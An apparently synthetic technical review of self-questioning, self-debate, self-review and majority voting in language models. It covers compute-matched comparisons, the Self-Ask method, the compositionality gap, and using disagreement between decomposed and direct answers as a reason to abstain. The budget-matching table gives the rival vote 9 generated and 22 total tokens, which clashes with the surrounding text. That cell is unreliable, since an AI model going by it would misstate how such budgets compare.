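# Self-questioning and self-debate in language models: when internal dialogue improves answers and when it wastes compute

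## What self-questioning and self-debate are, and how to test them fairly

Self-questioning and self-debate are ways of prompting a language model to hold a dialogue with itself before it answers. In self-questioning, the model poses and answers smaller questions before the main one. In self-debate, several voices, all produced by the same model, argue over the answer. In a related method, self-review, the model is prompted to check and revise its own draft without outside feedback. All three methods change the input text and lengthen the output but leave the model itself unchanged. Because generating more text takes more compute, each method raises the question of whether a simpler use of the same amount of compute would have done as well.

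A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. Software then picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The prompt is the text a user supplies at the start, which includes instructions, the question, and sometimes a few worked examples. The context window is the longest sequence the model can process at once, including both the prompt and everything the model has written since.

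A language model can use its own writing as scratch paper because each new token joins the input for the next. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the early model GPT-3 scored 15.6% without a chain of thought and 46.9% with one, according to *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024). A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that turn out right). OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) defines thinking tokens as the tokens in intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer.

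### One question, three dialogues

For example, the answer to "Who was president of the United States when the inventor of the telephone died?" is Warren Harding. Alexander Graham Bell died on 2 August 1922, exactly a year before Harding died and Calvin Coolidge succeeded him, so dating Bell's death a year too late can lead to the wrong president.

In self-questioning, a model asks itself questions and answers them in turn. For example, it writes "Who invented the telephone?" and answers "Alexander Graham Bell", then writes "When did Bell die?" and answers "August 1922". It then asks who was president that month and answers Harding. Self-Ask, the best-known version, puts these questions and answers in a fixed format.

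With self-review, the model might first write a wrong draft, such as "Bell died in 1923, so the president was Coolidge." A second prompt tells it to look for mistakes. It may then write that Bell died in 1922 and change the answer to Harding, or it may approve the wrong draft. If the draft had been right, the model could have changed it to a wrong answer.

With self-debate, one copy of the model answers Harding and another answers Coolidge, each with a reason. Each copy then reads the other's text and answers again. A round is one pass in which a model, or each of its copies, reads earlier text and gives a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a final answer has to be chosen, and Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds three usual ways to do this: a majority vote, a judge, or a unanimous consensus.

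A model can hold any of these dialogues within one context, writing every part itself, or between copies that each have their own context and generally exchange only text. The copies share the same weights and differ only in random sampling and in any roles their prompts assign. Two copies can reach their first answers independently, whereas in a single context the model generates the second answer with the first already in its context.

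### Three ways an extra turn could help

An extra turn might simply give the model more room to compute. A transformer, the design behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out per token. Writing down intermediate results lets it carry out more steps, because later passes can build on them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth with T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve; without those steps it can handle only a narrow class of highly parallel problems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a chain growing with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one growing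 in proportion to the input length adds real power on sequential problems. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

Extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when they are meaningless. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that transformers trained to emit rows of dots before answering did better on certain parallelizable problems than transformers that answered immediately. So when a debate beats a short answer, the improvement may come entirely from the extra tokens rather than from the arguing.

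A turn can also bring new information into the context, such as a search result, a program's output or a test result. A model talking to itself without tools has no such source. It can write out a fact stored in its weights, such as "Bell died in August 1922", so that later tokens can build on it, but an ordinary chain of thought does this just as well.

What about a message from another copy? Tran and Kiela give an argument from information theory that it cannot improve on a full context. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model has in its context, and M the messages that a group of models would derive from C. Since M depends on Y only through C, the data processing inequality gives

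$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Put concretely, a reader of C could always generate the messages itself and then guess as the group would have guessed, so the best possible reader of C makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M. The catch is "best possible". Real models use long or noisy contexts badly, and the two authors tested this by damaging the context on purpose. When they replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, a chain of workers passing messages forward overtook the single model; at 30% the single model was still ahead.

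The remaining possibility is that extra turns yield more candidate answers to choose from. This helps only if the right answer is then picked, and the model is not always good at picking it. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) drew eight solutions per mathematics problem from small open models and compared two ways of choosing among them: asking the model for the best one, or taking the most frequent answer. On the same samples, taking the most frequent answer did better by 8.0 and 11.3 percentage points on two benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by 5.3 and 17.3 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences fell to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

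A longer chain of thought provides one of these three benefits, room to compute, whether or not it is written as a conversation. The other two, new information and independent candidates, require something more.

### The two controls

A fair test therefore compares internal dialogue with both a single longer answer, which also gives the model more room to reason, and a vote among independent answers, which also supplies several candidates. If the dialogue doesn't beat both, the test hasn't shown that the conversation itself helps.

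*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), calls the vote self-consistency. The method prompts the model for a chain of thought, samples several with some randomness, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. If five samples on the telephone question end in Harding, Coolidge, Harding, Wilson and Harding, it returns Harding. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model of that time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. It needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers, names and multiple choice better than essays.

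Taking a majority vote over more samples pushes the result toward the answer the model already favors, which improves accuracy only if that answer is right. Suppose there are two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. A vote of five is then right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 85%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, those figures fall to 32% and 15%. With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, provided the wrong votes are scattered. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on hard science questions, a vote among 64 samples can be less accurate than a single sample because the model's most likely answer is wrong.

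Agreement is weaker evidence of truth for reasoning models, because two wrong answers to the same problem are more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found this in all ten comparisons when switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. Reasoning also left fewer problems on which the vote was in doubt. Across eight models, the two effects roughly canceled out on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and voting over eight answers removed roughly a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

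A quarter of the errors is a small gain, however, when a model makes very few. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro 15 times per problem on the same benchmark and had a second model pick the most consistent answer. Accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6%, but this took about 15 times the tokens. A dialogue that only ties with voting in such a setting has matched a method that is hardly worth the extra tokens.

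There are also problems on which voting among short chains of thought does not help but a longer chain does. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle with two separate paths of equal length, given as a shuffled list of links. The model must determine which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. The paper treats a chain of thought as a series of lookups, each revealing the neighbors of one point. A chain with enough lookups to walk the whole path is always right. A chain with fewer than about half that number is right exactly half the time, and voting among many such chains does no better than chance. The proof depends on this simplified model of reasoning, though experiments with actual reasoning models also found a minimum length below which voting did not help.

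### What a matched budget matches

A comparison on a matched budget gives each method the same amount of compute. Otherwise, a gain could come from the extra compute alone. Self-Refine, a form of self-review, makes seven calls to the model when it runs three cycles, for one draft, three critiques and three rewrites. Mirzaei points out that it should therefore be compared with a vote among seven fresh answers. For a more exact comparison, he sampled 16 answers per question, computed the accuracy and token cost of votes of eight sizes from 1 to 16, and joined those points with straight lines to form a curve. He then checked whether each method was more accurate than the curve at that method's measured cost. In 36 comparisons on mathematics, no method beat the curve by a statistically reliable margin.

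He also found that a method can look efficient because it never runs. Reflexion retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong, and with the smallest model it never retried, so its respectable score came from a plain chain of thought.

The unit used to measure the budget matters as much as matching the budgets. For example, three copies of a model might debate for three rounds, with a question of 100 tokens and answers of 300 tokens each. In the second and third rounds, every copy reads the question and all three answers from the previous round.

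| Quantity matched | Amount used by the debate | Size of the rival vote |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3 | 3 |
| Responses | 9 | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 2,700 | 9 |
| Total tokens, read and written | 9,000 | 22 |

Whether debate beats voting can depend on how many answers the vote uses. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), debate scored slightly higher than a vote among three answers, which matched the number of model copies in the debate, but clearly lower than a vote among nine, which matched the number of responses. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that a debate among three agents over three rounds gained 3.3 to 6.6 points over a single answer on the three tasks that left room for improvement, but had no advantage over a vote among nine answers.

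Counting the tokens a method reads usually makes dialogue look worse, because a vote rereads only the question. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, found that voting's lead over debate grew when they counted total tokens instead of calls. In Mirzaei's test of a model choosing among its own eight samples, the model trailed a vote in the worst case by 14.1 points when the two methods were matched on generated tokens and by 16.8 when they were matched on total tokens.

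The size of the budget can also reverse a result. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, debate averaged 37.0% and a single model 29.0% with 100 thinking tokens, though that was too few for either to reason usefully. With 1,000 tokens, the single model led 41.8% to 38.8%, and with 10,000 they were almost level.

At least one matched test favors refinement over voting. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) had five open models either write independent answers or refine one answer step by step, and refinement won in 43 of 45 configurations, once by 76.7% to 30.0%. However, they matched the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, so the two methods may not have used the same number of tokens. A limit that low may also cut off long solutions to competition problems, and a refining model can continue from the cutoff while an independent sample has to start over. The result still deserves serious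 attention because it comes from much larger models than Mirzaei's, and it suggests that building on earlier work can sometimes beat starting afresh.

Finally, a fair test should track both tokens and waiting time. The number of tokens largely determines the price, while waiting time depends on how many tokens must be generated one after another. The samples in a vote can all run at once, but each round of a dialogue must wait for the one before, so *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) sets separate budgets for tokens and waiting time. The method that scores higher for a given number of tokens can also be slower. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a study of competitive programming, sequential refinement scored about 0.49 at 160,000 tokens, compared with 0.45 for parallel attempts, but the parallel attempts took less time.

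## Self-Ask: answering a question through smaller questions

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced Self-Ask, the best-known form of self-questioning, in 2022. They designed it for multi-hop questions, which require a model to chain two or more facts, called hops. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" has two hops, because the model needs to know that Steven Spielberg directed the film and that he was born in 1946. Spielberg is the bridge between the two facts, and the question doesn't name him.

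### How the prompt works

A Self-Ask prompt starts with a few worked examples, followed by the new question. Each example contains a question, a line stating whether it needs follow-up questions, the follow-up questions with an intermediate answer after each, and the final answer. Language models tend to continue the pattern of a text, so the model answers the new question in the same format.

For the *Jaws* question, the model first writes that it needs follow-ups. It then writes "Who directed *Jaws*?" after the label "Follow up" and "Steven Spielberg" after the label "Intermediate answer". The next follow-up is "When was Steven Spielberg born?", and the answer is 1946. The model now has the facts it needs, so it writes the label for the final answer and repeats 1946. If the question had been "When did *Jaws* come out?", the model could have answered directly without follow-ups.

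In this basic form, the model generates the whole exchange as one continuous text, with no separate program to plan the steps. It can write the second follow-up only because it has already written Spielberg's name. Other questions have follow-ups that don't depend on each other. *RISE* (2025), a later method with the same "Follow up" format, includes the example "Who lived longer, Muhammad Ali or Alan Turing?" The two follow-ups, one about each man's age at death, could come in either order, and the model then has to compare the answers.

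A second version of Self-Ask sends the follow-up questions to a search engine. As Plaat and colleagues describe it, the search engine receives the first follow-up question, the model processes the result and writes another question, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer. Unlike the basic form, this version adds new information to the context. It also searches for answers to simple questions, which is useful because no page may answer the full question.

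Newer search systems keep the loop but divide it into separate calls to the model. *Stop-RAG* (2025) uses one prompt to give the model the main question and the record so far, with instructions to write only the next question, aimed at the missing fact. It uses another to have the model answer from only a Wikipedia snippet. *Hi-Q* (2026) instructs the model to answer the current sub-question, not the original one, and to return an empty answer if it doesn't find one.

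### The compositionality gap

Self-Ask addresses a specific failure, in which a model knows every fact it needs but does not combine them. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens. It is usually the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{questions with every part and the whole right}}{\text{questions with every part right}}$$

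Suppose a model is asked 100 two-hop questions. It answers both parts of 80 correctly, but answers the full question correctly for only 48 of those 80. The gap is 32 out of 80, or 40%. Studies that use another denominator get different percentages from the same results. Dividing the 32 failures by all 100 questions gives 32%. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, divide by the number of wrong answers, which would give 64% if the model got 50 of the 100 questions wrong.

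In the GPT-3 family, the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models improved faster on single facts than on questions that combined them, according to Plaat and colleagues. Self-Ask scored a few percentage points above an ordinary chain of thought on three benchmarks of multi-hop questions. Because a chain of thought also writes down the intermediate fact before the answer, this modest gain suggests that most of the benefit over an immediate answer comes from writing that fact, and only a little from phrasing it as a question. The comparison leaves open whether a vote among several chains of thought would have done as well for the same number of tokens.

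The gap persists in newer models, though it is now smaller in larger ones. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) built 18 two-step tasks, such as naming the birth year of a book's author or giving the Spanish for a word's opposite. They gave each model ten solved examples and had it answer immediately. The gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task.

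Averaged over four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, and from 74% to 49% across the OLMo 2 family. The improvement tapered off, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion one. These figures do not directly extend the GPT-3 results, because the earlier tests used full questions and these used bare input-output pairs.

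Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested two reasoning models, with up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning each. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same generation that does not reason before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o. The OpenAI pair is harder to interpret because the company has not published how the models differ. Still, training models to reason before answering narrowed the gap without any Self-Ask format.

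### Why writing the bridge down helps

When a model answers immediately, it has to find both facts in one pass through its layers, and in the right order. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, illustrate this with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Suppose the model stores the fact that John Lennon performed the song in layer 20, and the fact that Yoko Ono is his spouse in layer 10. By the time it identifies Lennon, it has already passed the layer that stores his spouse. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, the next pass starts at the bottom layer with his name in the input, so the order of the two layers no longer matters.

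The order in which a model's layers store the facts can't be the full explanation, though. The three researchers trained models on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing." The models learned the individual facts perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on combinations they had not seen in training. Forcing the first fact of each pair into earlier layers and the second into later ones did not fix this.

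The same study found that models can combine facts silently under some conditions. They succeeded when the two new facts appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. They could also often combine one new fact with one learned in their original training. A test that uses only invented facts would therefore underestimate this ability.

Models sometimes complete the first step but fail at the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a model retrieved the right intermediate answer, or bridge, but its higher layers often failed to use it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) knew nearly all the individual facts behind 20 two-hop questions but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first phrasing. A typical error was to stop at the bridge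 and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

A model can also answer correctly without a detectable intermediate step. When Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the intermediate layers of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, they saw a word's opposite appear before the opposite's Spanish translation. But on questions about the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. The model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. Sub-questions are therefore one way to reach an answer, but a model that answers immediately doesn't necessarily use them.

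Models answer multi-hop questions much better when the facts are in the context. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. It kept only chains in which the model knew every fact. From memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right, and no more than 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts instead, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all the models got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of three-hop questions.

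An intermediate answer in a Self-Ask trace puts a fact into the context in much the same way, if it is correct. But models can fail to combine facts even when the context states them all. When the prompt listed every link in a random network, the same three models almost always named a direct neighbor of a given point, but named a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. No model reliably did better than a one-in-three guess when asked for the birth year of one of these other people.

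### Answers without written steps

A model's ability to reason silently also depends on the type of bridge. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, since a model could have memorized those pairs. On the remaining questions, the best models combined known facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country and 5% when it was a year.

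The strongest models have since improved much. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly with no written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and the much older GPT-4 about 10% and 4%. The questions joined facts that rarely occur together, for instance by using the age at which someone died as the atomic number of an element. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

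Gemini and Opus 4 got those scores with filler after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. As with the rows of dots in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, the improvement must come from extra computation. Written reasoning still did far better. The later Claude Opus 4.5 got about 97% of the same kinds of questions right when it could reason first.

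OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do even more without written steps. Belgrade's airport is named after an inventor, and one question asked which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in his surname. Astra was right in all 20 attempts with no reasoning tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30%. When the chain began several facts earlier, with Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20% and Sol's to zero. These results come from only 24 handwritten prompts, so they give a rough idea of how long a chain each model can handle without written steps. For a model like Astra, writing out two familiar facts may add nothing, and the reason to write out steps is to handle longer chains and rarer facts.

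### Sub-questions across languages

Meng and colleagues tested whether sub-questions improve on ordinary written reasoning, using questions whose evidence is spread over two documents in different languages. One question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one says she was chief of protocol.

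The researchers took two English collections of multi-hop questions and dropped any question that the models could answer without all of the documents. They translated the rest into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese and ran their main tests on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. For two-hop questions in English, F1 fell from 56.1% when all the documents were in English to 50.8% when at least one was in another language. For four-hop questions, it fell from 40.5% to 30.9%.

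They then compared two remedies, an instruction to think step by step and a method that supplied the sub-questions in three stages. In the first stage, the model answered the question about the bridge. They then inserted its answer into the second sub-question, which the model answered next. In the last stage, the model received both sub-questions with its own answers and had to answer the original question.

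On questions where Gemma had answered both parts correctly but got the whole question wrong, the three-stage prompt raised the average F1 from 7.16% to 39.77%. Thinking step by step fixed only some of these failures. The gain is partly a selection effect, because the questions were chosen for the model's failures and its score had little room to fall. The result on the full set of questions is better evidence, and the sub-questions clearly beat thinking step by step there too.

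However, the sub-questions came from the dataset, so the model never had to work out what to ask. Meng and colleagues therefore present the result as an upper bound. The three-stage prompt also used several calls, while the chain of thought used one. The test shows that good sub-questions help, but in Self-Ask the model has to write them itself.

Even with good sub-questions, 39.77% is lower than one might expect, because the answer to the second sub-question in a two-hop chain should already be the final answer, and the last stage mostly has to copy it. Supplying the correct sub-answers made little difference on these questions. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which penalizes extra words and answers in the wrong language.

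There is also evidence against breaking every question into parts. When the question was in Chinese and the documents were in mixed languages, 33% of Gemma's correct answers were to questions whose first part it got wrong when asked separately, compared with 7% when both the question and the documents were in English. On such questions, Self-Ask could introduce a wrong intermediate answer that answering directly had avoided. However, accuracy on these questions dropped sharply when the researchers inserted documents on similar topics.

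### Training a model to ask

One way to get better sub-questions is to train a model to write them. In *One More Question is Enough*, Wang, Sabanis and colleagues (2025) did this for questions about company finances. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 financial conversations that broke larger questions into smaller ones. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that compared the answers given with and without the added questions. The reward was +2 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, +1 for keeping a right answer, −1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −2 for turning a right answer into a wrong one.

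The model wrote an average of 15 sub-questions per problem before training and 1.2 after both stages of training. GPT-4o wrote an average of 7.3 on the same task. The table shows the accuracy of three models on FinQA, a set of problems that usually take several calculations.

| Help given to the answering model | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 28.4% | 58.2% |
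| Instruction to reason step by step | 52.0% | 16.8% | 53.1% |
| Sub-questions written by GPT-4o | 50.0% | 51.4% | 49.8% |
| Short sub-questions, prompted with five handwritten examples | 51.5% | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| Sub-questions from the trained model | 54.0% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

GPT-4o's sub-questions helped the two weaker models but cost GPT-4o itself more than eight points. The paper attributes this to excessive detail and concludes that one well-chosen question does more good than many. The fourth row complicates that explanation. Prompting for short sub-questions still left GPT-4o below its unaided score, so brevity alone was not enough, and the training must have taught the model something about which question to ask. (The 16.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo is so low that it may reflect trouble with extracting answers as well as bad reasoning.)

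The benefit shrinks as the answering model gets stronger. Across four financial benchmarks, the trained sub-questions added an average of 10.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 67.9% to 59.1%.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, used sub-questions as hints for math problems. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to write the hints, rewarding it when at least one of several attempts with the hints reached the right answer. The hints were short and vague, usually two questions totaling 50 to 60 tokens. For a problem about students in two clubs, the questions were how to apply set theory and how to set up equations. When they instead rewarded success on a single attempt and no longer required the sub-question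 format, the hint-writing model solved the problem itself and gave the solution as the hint.

Adding the hints to the prompt improved a model's answers without further training. A model trained with the hints always in the prompt led for about the first 100 steps but then fell behind. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on the hints and exploring less on its own.

Their solution was to use hints only on problems the model usually failed. The model generated solutions with the hints in view, and was then trained to produce the correct ones from the question alone. It averaged 35.4% on four mathematics benchmarks without hints at test time. A version that kept the hints in during training reached 31.0%, barely more than the 30.4% from ordinary reinforcement learning. The sub-questions were most useful here for training the model to solve problems without them, which also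 saves the compute they would use at test time.

### Wrong questions and inherited answers

A self-questioning model can reach a wrong answer by asking the wrong sub-question, even if it answers every sub-question correctly. Suppose the first follow-up to the *Jaws* question is "Who wrote *Jaws*?" The model correctly answers that Peter Benchley wrote it and that he was born in 1940, then returns the wrong year. Fact-checking these answers would not reveal the mistake, because it lies in how the model broke the question into sub-questions.

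*RISE* tries to catch bad follow-ups by having the model judge whether each one is new and relevant to the main question. This can stop a model from repeating itself. But the instructions let the model accept information that gives only indirect context, so a question about the author of *Jaws* could easily pass. Decompositions can also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that solutions written with hints sometimes ignored cases the hints had not covered.

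The other main failure occurs when the model asks a good follow-up question but answers it wrongly. If it answers "George Lucas" to "Who directed *Jaws*?", it next asks when Lucas was born, correctly answers 1944, and gives that as the final answer. Nothing in the format makes the model check the first step. The scoring rules of *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark that grades multi-hop reasoning step by step, include a numerical version of the same problem, in which a period of 11 years becomes 12 partway through and makes the final result unreliable.

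Small error rates add up over a long chain. If each step is right with probability $p$, errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, a chain of $n$ steps is right with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, a chain of two steps is right 90% of the time, four steps 81% and six steps 74%. Voting among complete traces does not help if most of them contain the same false claim. A mismatch between the sub-answers and a direct answer can still be a sign of an error.

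Search can correct a factual error at the step where it arises. But if the model has already written "George Lucas", the next search will be about Lucas, and accurate results about him will not help. *Hi-Q* lets the model return an empty answer instead of guessing, but this only works if the model detects that it has not found the fact.

Finding the evidence does not guarantee a right answer either. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) studied models that searched repeatedly while answering scientific multi-hop questions. Mistral Large got 293 questions wrong, and for 280 of them the search had found the correct evidence for the final answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 175 out of 185. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often search succeeded overall, but they show that more searching would have fixed few of the remaining errors.

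Correct sub-answers may not lead to a correct final answer. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models on questions about facts that change over time, with the relevant facts in the prompt. In the roughly one-fifth of cases where models answered every sub-question correctly, they still got the main question wrong 88.9% of the time.

In mathematics, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared models' results on whole problems with their results on the intermediate steps. In 33% to 48% of the problem families, depending on the model, models appeared to fail at combining the steps. Removing grading errors reduced this to between 24% and 37%. The researchers then reran 18 clear failures, this time providing a plan and the correct answer to every step. On one of these problems, a model that had solved both steps in all eight attempts still failed the whole problem all eight times, while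 gpt-oss-20b solved it six times with the same help.

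## Sub-questions as a check on whether to trust an answer

Sub-questions can be useful even when they don't make a model more accurate. If a model answers a question directly and then reaches a different answer through sub-questions, at least one answer must be wrong, and the disagreement warns a user who has no other way to check. The sub-answers also give a person smaller claims to verify than the final answer, though this helps only if the model used them to reach it.

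### Asking the same question in three ways

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested the first idea on 1,433 multi-hop questions from six datasets. Nine models answered from memory, without a search tool. Each question came with a fixed list of sub-questions, which the researchers checked by hand to rule out wrong answers caused by a bad breakdown. For example, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the sub-questions cover the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those.

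Each model answered every question under three regimes. In the Direct regime, it received only the question and gave a one-line answer. In the Assistive regime, it received the whole list of sub-questions and answered them all in one response, much as in Self-Ask except that it didn't have to write the sub-questions. In the Incremental regime, it answered each sub-question in a separate call, with the earlier answers filled in but without seeing the original question. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on Bamboogle, a set of 123 questions, and on the harder MuSiQue.

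| Model | Bamboogle: Direct | Assistive | Incremental | MuSiQue: Direct | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 23.1% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 45.5% |

The smaller models gained a lot on Bamboogle, but the comparison overstates how much the sub-questions helped. The Direct prompt left no room to write out steps, and an ordinary chain of thought wasn't tested. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before answering in any regime. Across the six datasets, the lists of sub-questions never raised either model's score by more than five points, and in the worst case they lowered GPT-5.1's by almost eight.

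Sub-questions can narrow the compositionality gap, but they can't supply facts the model lacks. When asked how many more home runs one baseball player hit than another, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 142 without sub-questions. With the list of sub-questions, it identified the players as Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson, gave their totals as 660 and 141, and correctly answered 519.

The list can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Gemini correctly gave the birth date of the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* when asked directly. When the list made it name the artist first, it named the wrong one and gave that man's birth date.

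When GPT-5.1's Direct and Assistive (decomposed) answers disagreed, both were wrong 67% of the time. The Direct answer was right in 18% of these cases and the Assistive answer in 15%, so always switching to the Assistive answer would not have improved accuracy. Because both answers were usually wrong, disagreement is more useful as a reason to withhold the answer.

### When to say "I don't know"

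Madhwal and colleagues turned this into a rule for abstention, or declining to answer. The model answers once directly and once through sub-questions. A second model judges whether the two answers mean the same thing, and if they don't, the system replies "I don't know". Like voting, the rule relies on right answers recurring more reliably than wrong ones.

The counts here are calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle. The model's Direct answers were correct on 104 of the 123 questions. They disagreed with its Assistive answers on 14 questions, and the Direct answer was wrong on 12 of those. Abstaining on all 14 raises accuracy on the questions the model still answers from 85% to 94% (102 of 109), but withholds two correct answers. Seven errors remain because the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

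In this example, the rule has a precision of 86% (12 of the 14 rejected answers were wrong) and a recall of 63% (it caught 12 of the 19 errors). Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73. Asking GPT-5.1 whether it was sure of its answer scored 0.47. On CRAG, another of the datasets, asking scored higher than disagreement (0.66 versus 0.53). Abstaining when either method flagged the answer scored 0.75 there, because the two methods caught different errors.

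F1 makes the rule look better than it is for weak models. Qwen3 8B answered only 11.7% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, so a system that refused every question would have scored 0.94, higher than the rule's 0.91. A better measure here is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the rule reached 0.65 for Qwen on MuSiQue. For GPT-5.1, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the six datasets.

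An alternative to checking with sub-questions is to sample several direct answers and abstain when too few of them agree. Madhwal and colleagues tried this with seven samples. Requiring a simple majority caught few errors, but requiring six or seven matching answers worked much better. With the best cutoff, sampling averaged an F1 of 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on three datasets, compared with 0.61 for disagreement with the Assistive answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, sampling scored 0.67 and disagreement scored 0.89. The researchers chose the cutoffs on the same questions they scored, which favors sampling. Still, Gemini was the only frontier model in this comparison, and sub-questions gave it no clear advantage over repeating the question.

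The costs are similar too. These are averages over all models and datasets.

| Method | Calls | Total tokens | Cost relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 833 | 1.0 |
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 2 | 1,054 | 1.3 |
| Disagreement, Assistive | 4 | 4,702 | 5.6 |
| Disagreement, Incremental | 6.4 | 4,912 | 5.9 |
| Agreement among samples | 8 | 5,420 | 6.5 |

A person or a model also has to write the sub-questions. When Qwen2.5 72B wrote them, a manual check found 103 of 120 lists usable. A bad list could lead to an answer that differs from a correct direct answer, so the system would abstain unnecessarily.

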